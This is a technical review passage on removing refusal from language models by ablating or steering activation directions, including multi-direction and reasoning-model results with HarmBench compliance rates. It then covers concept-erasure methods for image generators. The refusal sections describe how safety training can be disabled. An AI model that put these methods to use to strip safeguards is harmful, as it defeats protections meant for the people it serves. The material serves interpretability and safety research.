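Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, looked for related directions instead of independent ones. They used a self-organising map, a grid of points fitted to a cloud of data so that neighbouring points on the grid cover neighbouring parts of the cloud. They fitted a 16-point grid to a model's activations on harmful requests, then subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from each point to get 16 candidate directions. With a one-point grid, the method reduces to the ordinary difference in means, because fitting moves the single point towards the average of the harmful activations.

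They then searched for the sets of two to seven candidates that produced the most harmful compliance when ablated together. The table shows the percentage of 159 HarmBench requests that each model complied with. It includes single directions that Piras and colleagues found using Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method.

| Model | One direction (difference in means) | One direction (gradient descent) | Two map directions | Best result with two to seven |
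|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |

Extra directions helped every model, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the single direction used for comparison. In Gemma 2 9B, a better single direction achieved nearly all of the gain. The single direction's low figure for Llama-3 8B is also surprising, because Arditi and colleagues ended nearly all refusals in the same model by ablating one direction. They used a different benchmark and scoring method, but the gap is large enough to suggest that this comparison used a poor single direction. The map directions also benefited from a search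 guided by harmful compliance.

Llama-2 7B is the strongest evidence that refusal needs several directions, because neither single direction had much effect on it. But Piras and colleagues tested it with its default system prompt. Arditi and colleagues had already found ablation much less effective with that prompt, and Piras and colleagues could not reproduce even that weaker result. The system prompt may therefore have reinforced much of the refusal that the extra directions removed.

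Many of the directions in the best sets were closely aligned with one another and with the difference in means. They were not redundant, because two vectors separated by a narrow angle still span a plane. In Llama-2 7B, ablating seven directions reduced the average distance between harmful requests and their centre from 5.85 to 1.25, and the distance between the harmful and harmless centres from 8.82 to 2.18. Ablating the extra directions thus reduced the differences among harmful requests as well as their average difference from harmless ones. In the invented model at the start of this section, ablating the average direction left fraud at (3, −3) and weapons at (−3, 3), and this difference was enough to keep the model refusing.

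### Different kinds of refusal

Most of this work concerns harmful requests, but chat models also refuse for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others covered incomplete requests, tasks the model cannot do, and questions that treat it as a person. One consisted of harmless requests that models refuse because they look dangerous.

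A separate refusal direction was computed for each category as a difference in means. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling error does not explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99. The directions fell into two broad groups, one for safety and content rules and one for requests the model could not properly answer.

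Steering with any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing both refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal). At the strengths in the main results, the models refused nearly everything, so similar scores there show little about whether the directions differ. Weaker steering is more informative. At one moderate strength, Gemma's over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, so some directions had a stronger effect than others. But the trade-off was similar for six quite different directions. At the strength where each one brought over-refusal to about two thirds, refusal of harmful requests was between 95% and 100%.

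The choice of direction affected how the models refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it cited the limits of what an AI can do in every refusal they sampled. With the direction for professional advice, it gave safety or ethical reasons every time. In Llama, the same two directions produced a less consistent difference in style.

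Ablation separated the categories more clearly. The researchers ablated a direction for safety refusals in Gemma, then tested the model on requests it had previously refused. It no longer refused any of those about crime or hate speech, but it still declined 45% of the questions that treated it as a person and 34% of the incomplete requests. Some refusals evidently did not depend on the safety direction.

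The paper's summary reports success rates of 70 to 87% for removing refusals of every kind with one direction built from all the categories. However, its detailed results show that these figures come from the best-performing selection of requests for each model, and one of those selections came from a single dataset. Directions built by sampling evenly from all 11 categories averaged 35 to 46%. Even within one dataset, WildGuardMix (a collection of safety tests), two selections of examples gave directions that ended 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals. So when ablating one direction fails, a direction estimated from different examples might still succeed.

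To explain why such different directions steer alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary for Gemma had 16,384 features. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. About 880 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Others, such as features linked to legal disclaimers or requests to transcribe audio, ranked that high for only a few categories. On this account, each direction is a different mixture of shared and specialised features, and steering with any of them activates the shared ones.

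Averaging the directions of ten features was enough to steer refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect. A list of 1,000 is therefore longer than steering requires, and being on it does not show that a feature causes refusal. The meanings of the features are also uncertain. The researchers labeled them with GPT-4, which linked one feature to harmful public messages in one dataset and to unsupported media in another.

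### How many dimensions give control

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the intervention uses more directions, up to $t$, and hardly improves after that. Control means both causing the behaviour by adding the directions and suppressing it by ablating them. When measuring control, they also required coherent replies, so that breaking the model would not count as success.

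Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B with one, two, three and five directions. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models, and several methods of estimating that direction worked. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' finding and with the cone results. It is also compatible with the gains Piras and colleagues reported, partly because Wang and colleagues counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal, whereas HarmBench counts only harmful compliance.

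The result was very different when an instruction told the model to refuse every request, even harmless ones. Five directions could not control this refusal reliably. Ablation had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. The direction for safety refusals did not help much either. A model that declines because of an instruction seems to rely on something other than what safety training produced, even if its reply sounds the same. One weakness of the comparison is that Wang and colleagues estimated the safety directions from requests alone, but the others from text that already included a refusal or an answer. The second set may therefore reflect what a written refusal looks like instead of what leads the model to write one.

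### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model has to begin either a refusal or an answer with its first words. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which it uses as input for the text that follows, so the choice between refusing and answering can be made at many more points. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether that choice is made before the reasoning or during it. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five replies from each chain, then scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

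Fixing the chain of thought made the outcome more predictable in all four models, so the request alone does not determine whether a model refuses. The average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS started with a low figure because it refused many requests every time, but fixing its reasoning still made the result almost certain.

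The researchers then studied requests where the reasoning most affected the outcome. In the DeepSeek model, a single opening sentence often decided the result. The model usually refused if that sentence described a user asking for something harmful, but usually complied if it treated the request as the model's own problem to work out, even when the two sentences were otherwise almost the same. A second model trained on the same teacher's reasoning showed the same pattern. In GPT-OSS, the decision formed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that training by imitation may have taught the smaller models the form of deliberation without its full function, but the models also differ in size. The researchers chose requests with unstable outcomes, so the results may not apply to clear-cut cases.

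The written reasoning feeds back into the model, so it can counteract an intervention on the activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) showed this in the same DeepSeek model in *Beyond a Single Direction*. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote a new chain under steering, the figure rose to 94%. The new chain retained about half of that effect after the steering stopped. Part of the decision was by then in the text, which ablating a direction would not directly change.

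Studies disagree on whether one direction controls refusal in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation increased compliance in all four of their models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that, in GPT-OSS-20B, a direction estimated at the end of the request reversed only 4% of refusals while keeping the text coherent. A direction averaged over the chain of thought reversed 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found a direction that could both suppress and induce refusal in Qwen3 14B, the same model in which Winninger's single direction had produced harmful answers to only 6% of requests. Since results can differ this much for one model, a failed ablation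 in another model doesn't show that no better direction exists.

### What the evidence supports

More than one direction represents refusal. The differences between categories are evidence of this, and so are direct readings of the activations. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a classifier using the whole activation detected refusal better than the best single direction in Qwen models of all four sizes tested. Its score was 0.06 to 0.12 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the extra information may not influence what the model does, and the studies disagree on how many dimensions represent refusal.

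One well-chosen direction is usually enough to control whether an ordinary chat model refuses a harmful request. Many different directions work, so success with one does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal. The claim that one direction is enough is weaker for reasoning models, and it fails for the instructed refusals that Wang and colleagues tested.

Ending refusal altogether generally takes more than one direction. In some models, removing one direction ends nearly all refusal of harmful requests, but other kinds of refusal can remain. No study has established how many directions would be enough. Even after Piras and colleagues removed the best set of directions they found, Llama-2 7B failed to comply with 41% of HarmBench requests. That figure includes both refusals and replies that weren't useful enough to count as harmful.

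## Erasing a concept by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an image generator to erase a concept needs a more explicit target than refusal training does, because the developer has to decide what noise the model should predict when a prompt names that concept. The best-known method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in March 2023. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of ESD for SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, and for FLUX, neither of which Gandikota and colleagues tested.

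### Deriving the training target

ESD starts from a description of the images that the edited model should produce. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones and $c$ for the concept. The desired distribution is

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model generates the image $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is an example of the concept. Dividing by the second probability makes examples of the concept rarer, and $\eta$ sets how much rarer. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two images, one with a 0.9 probability of being in Van Gogh's style and the other with a 0.1 probability. The edited model should generate the 0.1 image nine times as often as the 0.9 image if $\eta = 1$, and 81 times as often if $\eta =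 2$.

A diffusion model does not compute these probabilities. What it can estimate is the score, the gradient of the log probability, which gives the direction in which a small change to an image would make it more probable. Bayes' rule says that $P(c \mid x) = P(x \mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Substituting this, taking logs and differentiating with respect to $x$ removes $P(c)$ and the normalising constant, since neither depends on $x$. That leaves

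$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\big(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

At any given noise level, the noise a diffusion model predicts is its estimate of the score multiplied by a negative constant. The constant is the same for every term, so noise predictions can replace the scores:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

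The right-hand side is the training target for the noisy image $x_t$ at step $t$. Its first term is the original model's prediction without a prompt. The bracket is the change in that prediction when the prompt names the concept. Classifier-free guidance multiplies this change to strengthen a prompt's effect. ESD subtracts it, so the edited model moves away from the concept when a prompt names it.

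As an invented example, suppose one number in the predicted noise is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The prompt adds 0.3, so with $\eta = 1$ the training target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. Guidance then enlarges this reversal when the model generates a picture. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model would use $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. If training reached its target exactly and left the unprompted prediction at 0.2, the edited model would use $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.3) = -2.05$.

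The derivation starts from a distribution that makes the concept rarer in everything the model generates, but its last step limits the training target to the prediction for the prompt $c$. The edit's effect on other prompts depends on how the change in the weights generalises.

Training needs two copies of the model but no new images. The developer supplies only a short description of the concept, such as an artist's name. The copy being edited generates partly denoised pictures from this description. The frozen original predicts the noise in each picture once with the description and once without it, and the formula combines the two predictions into a training target for the edited copy.

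The teacher has to stay frozen. If the targets came from the edited copy instead, the bracketed difference would change sign once the model had learned to move away from the concept. With $\eta = 1$ and an unchanged unprompted prediction, the next target would be the original Van Gogh prediction.

### Which weights to change

The same target has different effects depending on which layers training can change. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the word was in the prompt. Self-attention, through which parts of the image exchange information, contributed in both cases.

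"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" therefore proposed two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when a prompt names the concept. ESD-u changes the U-Net's other layers, and its effect depends less on whether the prompt names the concept.

ESD-x is better suited than ESD-u to erasing an artist's style. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also weakened other artists' styles in the generated pictures. ESD-x removed his style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles largely unchanged.

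Erasing nudity calls for the opposite choice, ESD-u, because a model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Many prompts in I2P, the benchmark for inappropriate images, don't mention nudity. On I2P's sexual category, two automatic classifiers together flagged 35% of the original model's images as inappropriate. With both methods at the same strength ($\eta = 3$), erasing "nudity" reduced this to 23% with ESD-x and 12% with ESD-u.

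However, erasing a phrase with ESD-x evidently also partly erases related phrases. The researchers used it to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted each edited model for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in 38 on average from the edited models.

### What the first tests found

To test style erasure, Gandikota and colleagues chose four living or recent artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen participants saw five genuine works at a time, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another image came from the same artist. Each participant gave about 170 ratings.

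| Image shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Genuine work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Genuine work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion, prompted with the artist's name | 3.21 |
| The same after ESD-x erased the artist | 1.12 |

Participants rated the unedited model's imitations about as likely to be by the artist as real work by a similar artist. After ESD-x, they were almost certain that the images were by someone else. This rating was far below the one for similar artists, which suggests that the edit removed more than the features that distinguish one artist from their closest peers.

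Two methods that steer the model away from an artist during generation, without changing its weights, scored 2.00 and 2.22. ESD-x also better preserved the model's ability to imitate artists it had not erased. Imitations of those artists averaged 2.92, compared with 3.21 for the unedited model and 2.50 and 2.44 for the other two methods.

For nudity, the researchers ran the edited model on the same I2P prompts that had produced 796 flagged images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 with version 2.0. ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ reduced version 1.4's total to 134, a cut of 83% from a short fine-tuning run. Retraining on filtered data, which takes far more compute, cut it by 48%. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the difference between them may not be due to filtering alone. The detector also made some mistakes, which the researchers found by checking images by hand.

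Stronger erasure did more damage to the model's other images. Raising $\eta$ to 3 removed 88% of the flagged images, and raising it to 10 removed 92%. But a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures fell by 7% at $\eta = 1$, 14% at $\eta = 3$ and 34% at $\eta = 10$.

Object classes were harder to erase cleanly. Across ten classes, ESD-u lowered a classifier's average accuracy from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing "French horn" almost eliminated French horns but badly distorted other objects. Erasing "church" removed mainly crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures.

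*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a later benchmark, found much more damage to neighbouring styles than the user study had. Wei and colleagues erased 40 art styles one at a time and used a classifier to judge the results. With ESD, the classifier did not detect the erased style in 98.3% of images whose prompts named it, compared with 32.2% for the unedited model. But its recognition of the most similar styles fell from 68.7% to 20.0%, and of randomly chosen styles from 67.5% to 31.3%. Wei and colleagues describe ESD as a cross-attention edit, so the wider reach of ESD-u probably does not explain the difference from the user study. They tested many more styles, and a classifier that must pick one of 129 labels may detect changes that a human viewer would disregard. Even so, the user study covered only five artists and had 13 participants, so it is weak evidence that style erasure leaves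 other styles intact.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) suggest in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that such damage occurs because a model's representation of one artist's style includes colours and brushwork that other artists share. Removing the whole representation therefore also removes part of their styles.

### Replacing the concept with an anchor

ESD specifies what the model should move away from, but not what it should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, introduced Concept Ablation, which specifies a replacement. The developer chooses an anchor concept, usually a broader category, and trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as the anchor. A prompt for Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous pet, then produces some other cat, and a prompt for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh produces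 an ordinary painting of olive trees.

Formally, the method brings the distribution of images for the unwanted prompt $c^*$ close to the distribution for the anchor prompt $c$. For a diffusion model, this comes down to matching two noise predictions:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t)\|\,\big]$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on the step. Each update holds the anchor prediction fixed and adjusts only the prediction for $c^*$. Unlike ESD, the method can use the model being edited as its own teacher, because the prediction for "cat" is supposed to stay the same throughout training. An additional loss on ordinary pictures of the anchor helps keep that prediction stable, which matters when the unwanted phrase contains the anchor word, as "Grumpy Cat" does. The model generates the training pictures, and erasing one concept takes about five minutes.

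*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) puts both methods into one general form, in which the edited model's prediction for the erased prompt must match the original model's prediction for a target prompt. ESD fits this form exactly only when $\eta = 0$, because the bracketed term then disappears and the empty prompt serves as the anchor. With any larger $\eta$, the target moves past the empty-prompt prediction and need not correspond to any prompt.

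Choosing the anchor gives the developer more control over what replaces the erased concept. Kumari and colleagues found that "British Shorthair Cat" and the biological family name "Felidae" also worked as anchors for Grumpy Cat. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the choice affects how much erasure damages other concepts, and proposes an automatic search for a suitable anchor for each erased concept.

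Erasure can still go wrong when a method uses an anchor. In the *EMMA* tests, Concept Ablation kept a named art style out of 86.4% of images, but recognition of similar styles fell to 27.7%, not much better than with ESD. It had little effect on everyday objects, which still appeared in 83.5% of the images whose prompts named them.

### Training against the concept

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Normally, each update lowers the model's error at predicting the noise in a picture. Gradient ascent raises this error on pictures of the unwanted concept. It rewards any prediction that is wrong enough, without specifying what the model should draw instead.

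Kumari and colleagues tried this as a baseline, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights. As training continued, the model's pictures turned into noise, and its pictures of related concepts got worse. Erasing R2-D2 this way, for example, damaged pictures of BB-8, another *Star Wars* robot, more than Concept Ablation did.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, proposed a less direct route. They first fine-tune the model to produce the unwanted concept, using pictures of it with empty captions. The resulting change in the weights is the task vector. They then subtract a multiple of it from the original weights:

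$$\theta' = \theta^* - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ denotes the fine-tuned weights and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit (not the guidance scale). After a single training step, subtracting the task vector would be the same as a step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the two differ, because fine-tuning towards a concept converges as the error approaches its minimum, whereas gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

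Like gradient ascent, the task vector does not specify what should replace the concept. Subtracting it makes the model worse at generating the concept in general, rather than changing its response to a name, which is why the captions are empty. Pham and colleagues chose this approach because they believed ESD mostly blocks prompts close to the one used in training. Larger values of $\alpha$ erase the concept more thoroughly but also harm unrelated images. Leaving some layers out of the subtraction reduces this harm.

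*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these approaches on ten kinds of object and three art styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the named concept in images generated from ordinary prompts.

| Method | Erased concept | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
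| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All of them passed the basic test of not drawing the concept when asked, so they differed most clearly in how much they damaged everything else. After gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, a model often drew one consistent substitute for the erased concept, while the ESD models drew a variety of things. Lu and colleagues suggest that the first two methods make the concept unlikely, so the model draws a nearby concept instead, whereas ESD interferes with the prompt's guidance and leaves the picture close to an unprompted one. They caution that this pattern alone is not a reliable test, because a model that merely avoids a concept could also have a consistent substitute.

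### Styles, copies and training data

Copyright was one reason for developing these methods. In January 2023, several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion, and Kumari and colleagues argue that creators should be able to opt out of large models "at any time for any image they have created". Erasing an artist's style only stops the model from imitating that style when a prompt names the artist, which is narrower than such an opt-out.

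As Bogen and colleagues explain, US copyright law protects original works, such as a particular painting, but not the ideas in them. A general style is usually not protected, although a picture in that style may still copy a particular work. Courts decide this by asking whether the two are substantially similar in expression, which no formula can determine. The low ratings after ESD-x therefore show that the imitations became unconvincing, but not that the earlier pictures infringed copyright or that later ones could not.

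A separate problem is that diffusion models sometimes memorise training images and reproduce them almost exactly when given the right caption. Kumari and colleagues adapted Concept Ablation to eight such cases by training the model to respond to the caption with varied pictures of similar content. The average share of outputs that closely matched the memorised image fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. This shows that the captions now rarely trigger copies, but not that the images have been removed from the weights.

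Erasing a single work is also partly separate from erasing its artist's style. Gandikota and colleagues used a version of ESD to erase Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with little effect on his general style, although erasing several artworks at once distorted other memorised ones. Conversely, after Kumari and colleagues ablated Van Gogh's style, their model still generated a version of *The Starry Night* when prompted with its title, so they had to ablate the title separately.

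None of these edits removes the influence of an artist's work on the model. Xie and colleagues therefore distinguish concept erasure from machine unlearning, which targets particular training examples. A style may come from a large set of pictures that nobody has identified. ESD even depends on their influence, because it uses what the frozen teacher learned about the style to compute the direction away from it. Bogen and colleagues think suppressing outputs would probably not satisfy a law that required a developer to delete an artist's pictures from the training data.

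Deleting the pictures might not protect the style either. *Opt-In Art* (2024) found that a model can learn an artist's style from a few examples without first training on a large collection of art. Someone could therefore teach the style to a model whose developer had excluded that artist's work.

### The claim of permanence

The ESD paper's abstract makes a stronger claim about security than its main text. It says that the method removes concepts permanently, so "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". But Gandikota and colleagues only tested what the edited models generated from ordinary prompts. Later recovery experiments tested what a determined user with the weights could restore. Kumari and colleagues were more cautious, writing that their method would not stop a user with full access to the weights from reintroducing the concept, and that even someone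 without the weights might find a prompt that still produced it.

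## Closed-form erasure and its resemblance to refusal removal

Closed-form edits need no training and can erase a concept from an image generator much faster than fine-tuning. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured 3,720 seconds for ESD and 1,400 for Concept Ablation, which both use fine-tuning, and 1.2 for Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the best-known closed-form method. UCE in its simplest form and refusal removal both change each weight matrix they edit by a rank-one term. The two formulas look like mirror images, and deriving UCE's shows how similar the two edits are.

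### From blue roses to erased artists

UCE grew out of TIME, a method for changing a model's defaults for details that a prompt leaves out, such as the colour of roses. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME. The method takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for "roses" in the destination prompt also encodes the colour. TIME changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers so that the "roses" vector from the source prompt produces almost the same keys and values as the one from the destination prompt. A penalty on the total change to each matrix limits the effect on other prompts.

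The penalty does not precisely control which prompts an edit affects. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, such as turning dogs green. The edited models produced the requested change in 88% of images from the source prompt and 69% of images from related prompts ("a puppy"). But on neighbouring prompts ("a cat"), whose images should not have changed, the share of correct images fell from 90% to 68%. A stronger penalty protected neighbouring prompts better but made the edit less effective on related prompts.

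In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (August 2023), Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues added a list of concepts to preserve. They used their method, UCE, to erase styles and objects, reduce nudity, and balance the gender and race of people in pictures of various professions. They also showed that their formula includes MEMIT, a method for editing facts in language models, as a special case, so this kind of algebra was already in use on both language models and image generators.

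### Deriving the edit

Let $W_0$ be one of the original key or value matrices and $W$ the edited version. The developer lists concepts to erase, $E$, and concepts to preserve, $P$. Each erased concept has a text vector $c_i$ and an anchor $c_i^*$. Gandikota and colleagues used "art" as the anchor for an artist's name and the empty prompt for nudity. If a name has several tokens, UCE uses the vector of the last one. The edited matrix should treat each erased concept as its anchor and each preserved concept as before:

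$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|_F^2$$

The last term is TIME's penalty, the sum of the squared changes to all the matrix's entries. This version, with adjustable weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda$, comes from Gong and colleagues. The original UCE objective has only the first two terms, equally weighted, and produces the third by adding the coordinate axes to the preservation list. Without the third term, the problem would have many solutions when the list of concepts is short.

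The objective is quadratic in $W$, so its minimum is where the derivative is zero. After dividing by 2, that condition is

$$\sum_{E}(Wc_i-W_0c_i^*)c_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_{P}(W-W_0)c_jc_j^\top+\lambda(W-W_0)=0$$

Moving the terms with $W$ to one side gives $WB=W_0A$, and therefore

$$W=W_0AB^{-1},\qquad A=\sum_E c_i^*c_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I,\qquad B=\sum_E c_ic_i^\top+\lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I$$

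$A$ and $B$ differ only in that $A$ has anchors where $B$ has erased concepts. If every anchor were the same as its concept, the two would cancel and nothing would change.

The matrix $M=AB^{-1}$ depends only on text vectors, not on the image generator's weights, so the same $M$ multiplies every key and value matrix in every layer. Because $(W_0M)c=W_0(Mc)$, editing the weights has the same effect as leaving them unchanged and multiplying each text vector by $M$ before it enters the U-Net. UCE therefore changes which text vectors produce a concept but not the layers that turn keys and values into a picture, so it suppresses the concept rather than removing it.

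### One concept and one anchor

With a single concept $c$, a single anchor $c^*$ and no preservation list, the solution is

$$W=W_0\,(c^*c^\top+\lambda I)(cc^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

The first bracket equals $(cc^\top+\lambda I)+(c^*-c)c^\top$. Its first part cancels against the inverse and leaves $W_0$. For the second part, note that multiplying $c$ by $cc^\top+\lambda I$ only rescales it, by $\lambda+\|c\|^2$, so the inverse divides by that number:

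$$W=W_0+\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,c^\top}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}$$

Applied to any text vector $x$, this becomes

$$Wx=W_0\big(x+s\,(c^*-c)\big),\qquad s=\frac{c^\top x}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}$$

The number $s$ measures how much $x$ overlaps with the concept, and the edit replaces that amount of $c$ with the same amount of the anchor.

For an example with invented numbers, take $W_0=I$, $c=(2,0)$ and $c^*=(0,1)$. With $\lambda=1$, the concept's own vector has $s=4/5$, and the edited matrix maps it to

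$$(2,0)+0.8\times(-2,1)=(0.4,\,0.8)$$

A fifth of the concept remains. As $\lambda$ tends to 0, $s$ tends to 1 and the result tends to the anchor, $(0,1)$.

The formula also explains why making dogs green also made cats green. Any vector that overlaps with $c$ shifts towards the anchor, and "cat" presumably overlaps with "dog". Ordinary prompts may shift too, because $s$ measures overlap relative to zero rather than to a typical text vector. Refusal ablation also treats zero as neutral.

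A preservation list corrects for this by changing how the edit measures overlap. With one erased concept and any number of preserved ones, the formula is

$$W=W_0+W_0(c^*-c)\,c^\top B^{-1}$$

The edit still adds a multiple of $c^*-c$, but it uses $B^{-1}c$ instead of $c$ to decide how much, and this vector tilts away from the preserved concepts. Suppose the example also has to preserve $(1.2, 1.6)$. As $\lambda$ tends to 0, the edited matrix becomes

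$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0.5&0.625\end{pmatrix}$$

It maps $c$ to the anchor and leaves $(1.2,1.6)$ unchanged, but it now moves the anchor's own vector from $(0,1)$ to $(0.75,0.625)$. Protecting one neighbour therefore shifts the side effect to the anchor. Two dimensions leave little room to avoid such side effects. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but a long list of artists can span those too.

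### How many artists UCE can erase

From a set of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and preserved the rest. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), and with a CLIP score for how well each image matches its prompt (higher is better). The test prompts were ordinary photo captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | FID | CLIP score |
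|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 100 | 900 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

With 100 artists erased, image quality stayed close to the original model's, though the same prompt and starting noise often gave a noticeably different picture. With 500 erased, the model had lost much of its ability to draw ordinary scenes. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability.

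The design can't separate that explanation from a simpler one, because the preservation list shrank as the erasure list grew. In the objective, each erased artist adds a term that pulls towards "art", and each preserved artist adds one that holds the matrix in place. A second experiment suggests that the balance between them matters a great deal. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used UCE to erase 100 artists but preserved only 100 others, and the FID was 77.72, compared with 14.04 for the original model. So the limit isn't fixed at 100 artists. Even when erasing only ten, Gandikota and colleagues found that they had to preserve at least 500 others to have almost no effect on artists outside both lists.

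Some later methods make preservation a strict condition instead of weighing it against other goals. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes SPEED as redirecting a concept to an anchor while allowing only changes that don't affect a set of retained concepts. *HOSE* (2026) similarly restricts its update to directions at right angles to the concepts it preserves. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) multiplies by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a correction, which changes the directions of vectors but not their lengths or the angles between them.

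### What MACE, RECE and SPACE change

UCE edits the model's response to the last token of a name, but the text encoder has already spread information about the name to other tokens. Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the end-of-text token, and the model still drew a puppy. Their method, MACE, therefore applies the least-squares formula to the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, it gives the other words the keys and values they would have had if "sky" had replaced "airplane".

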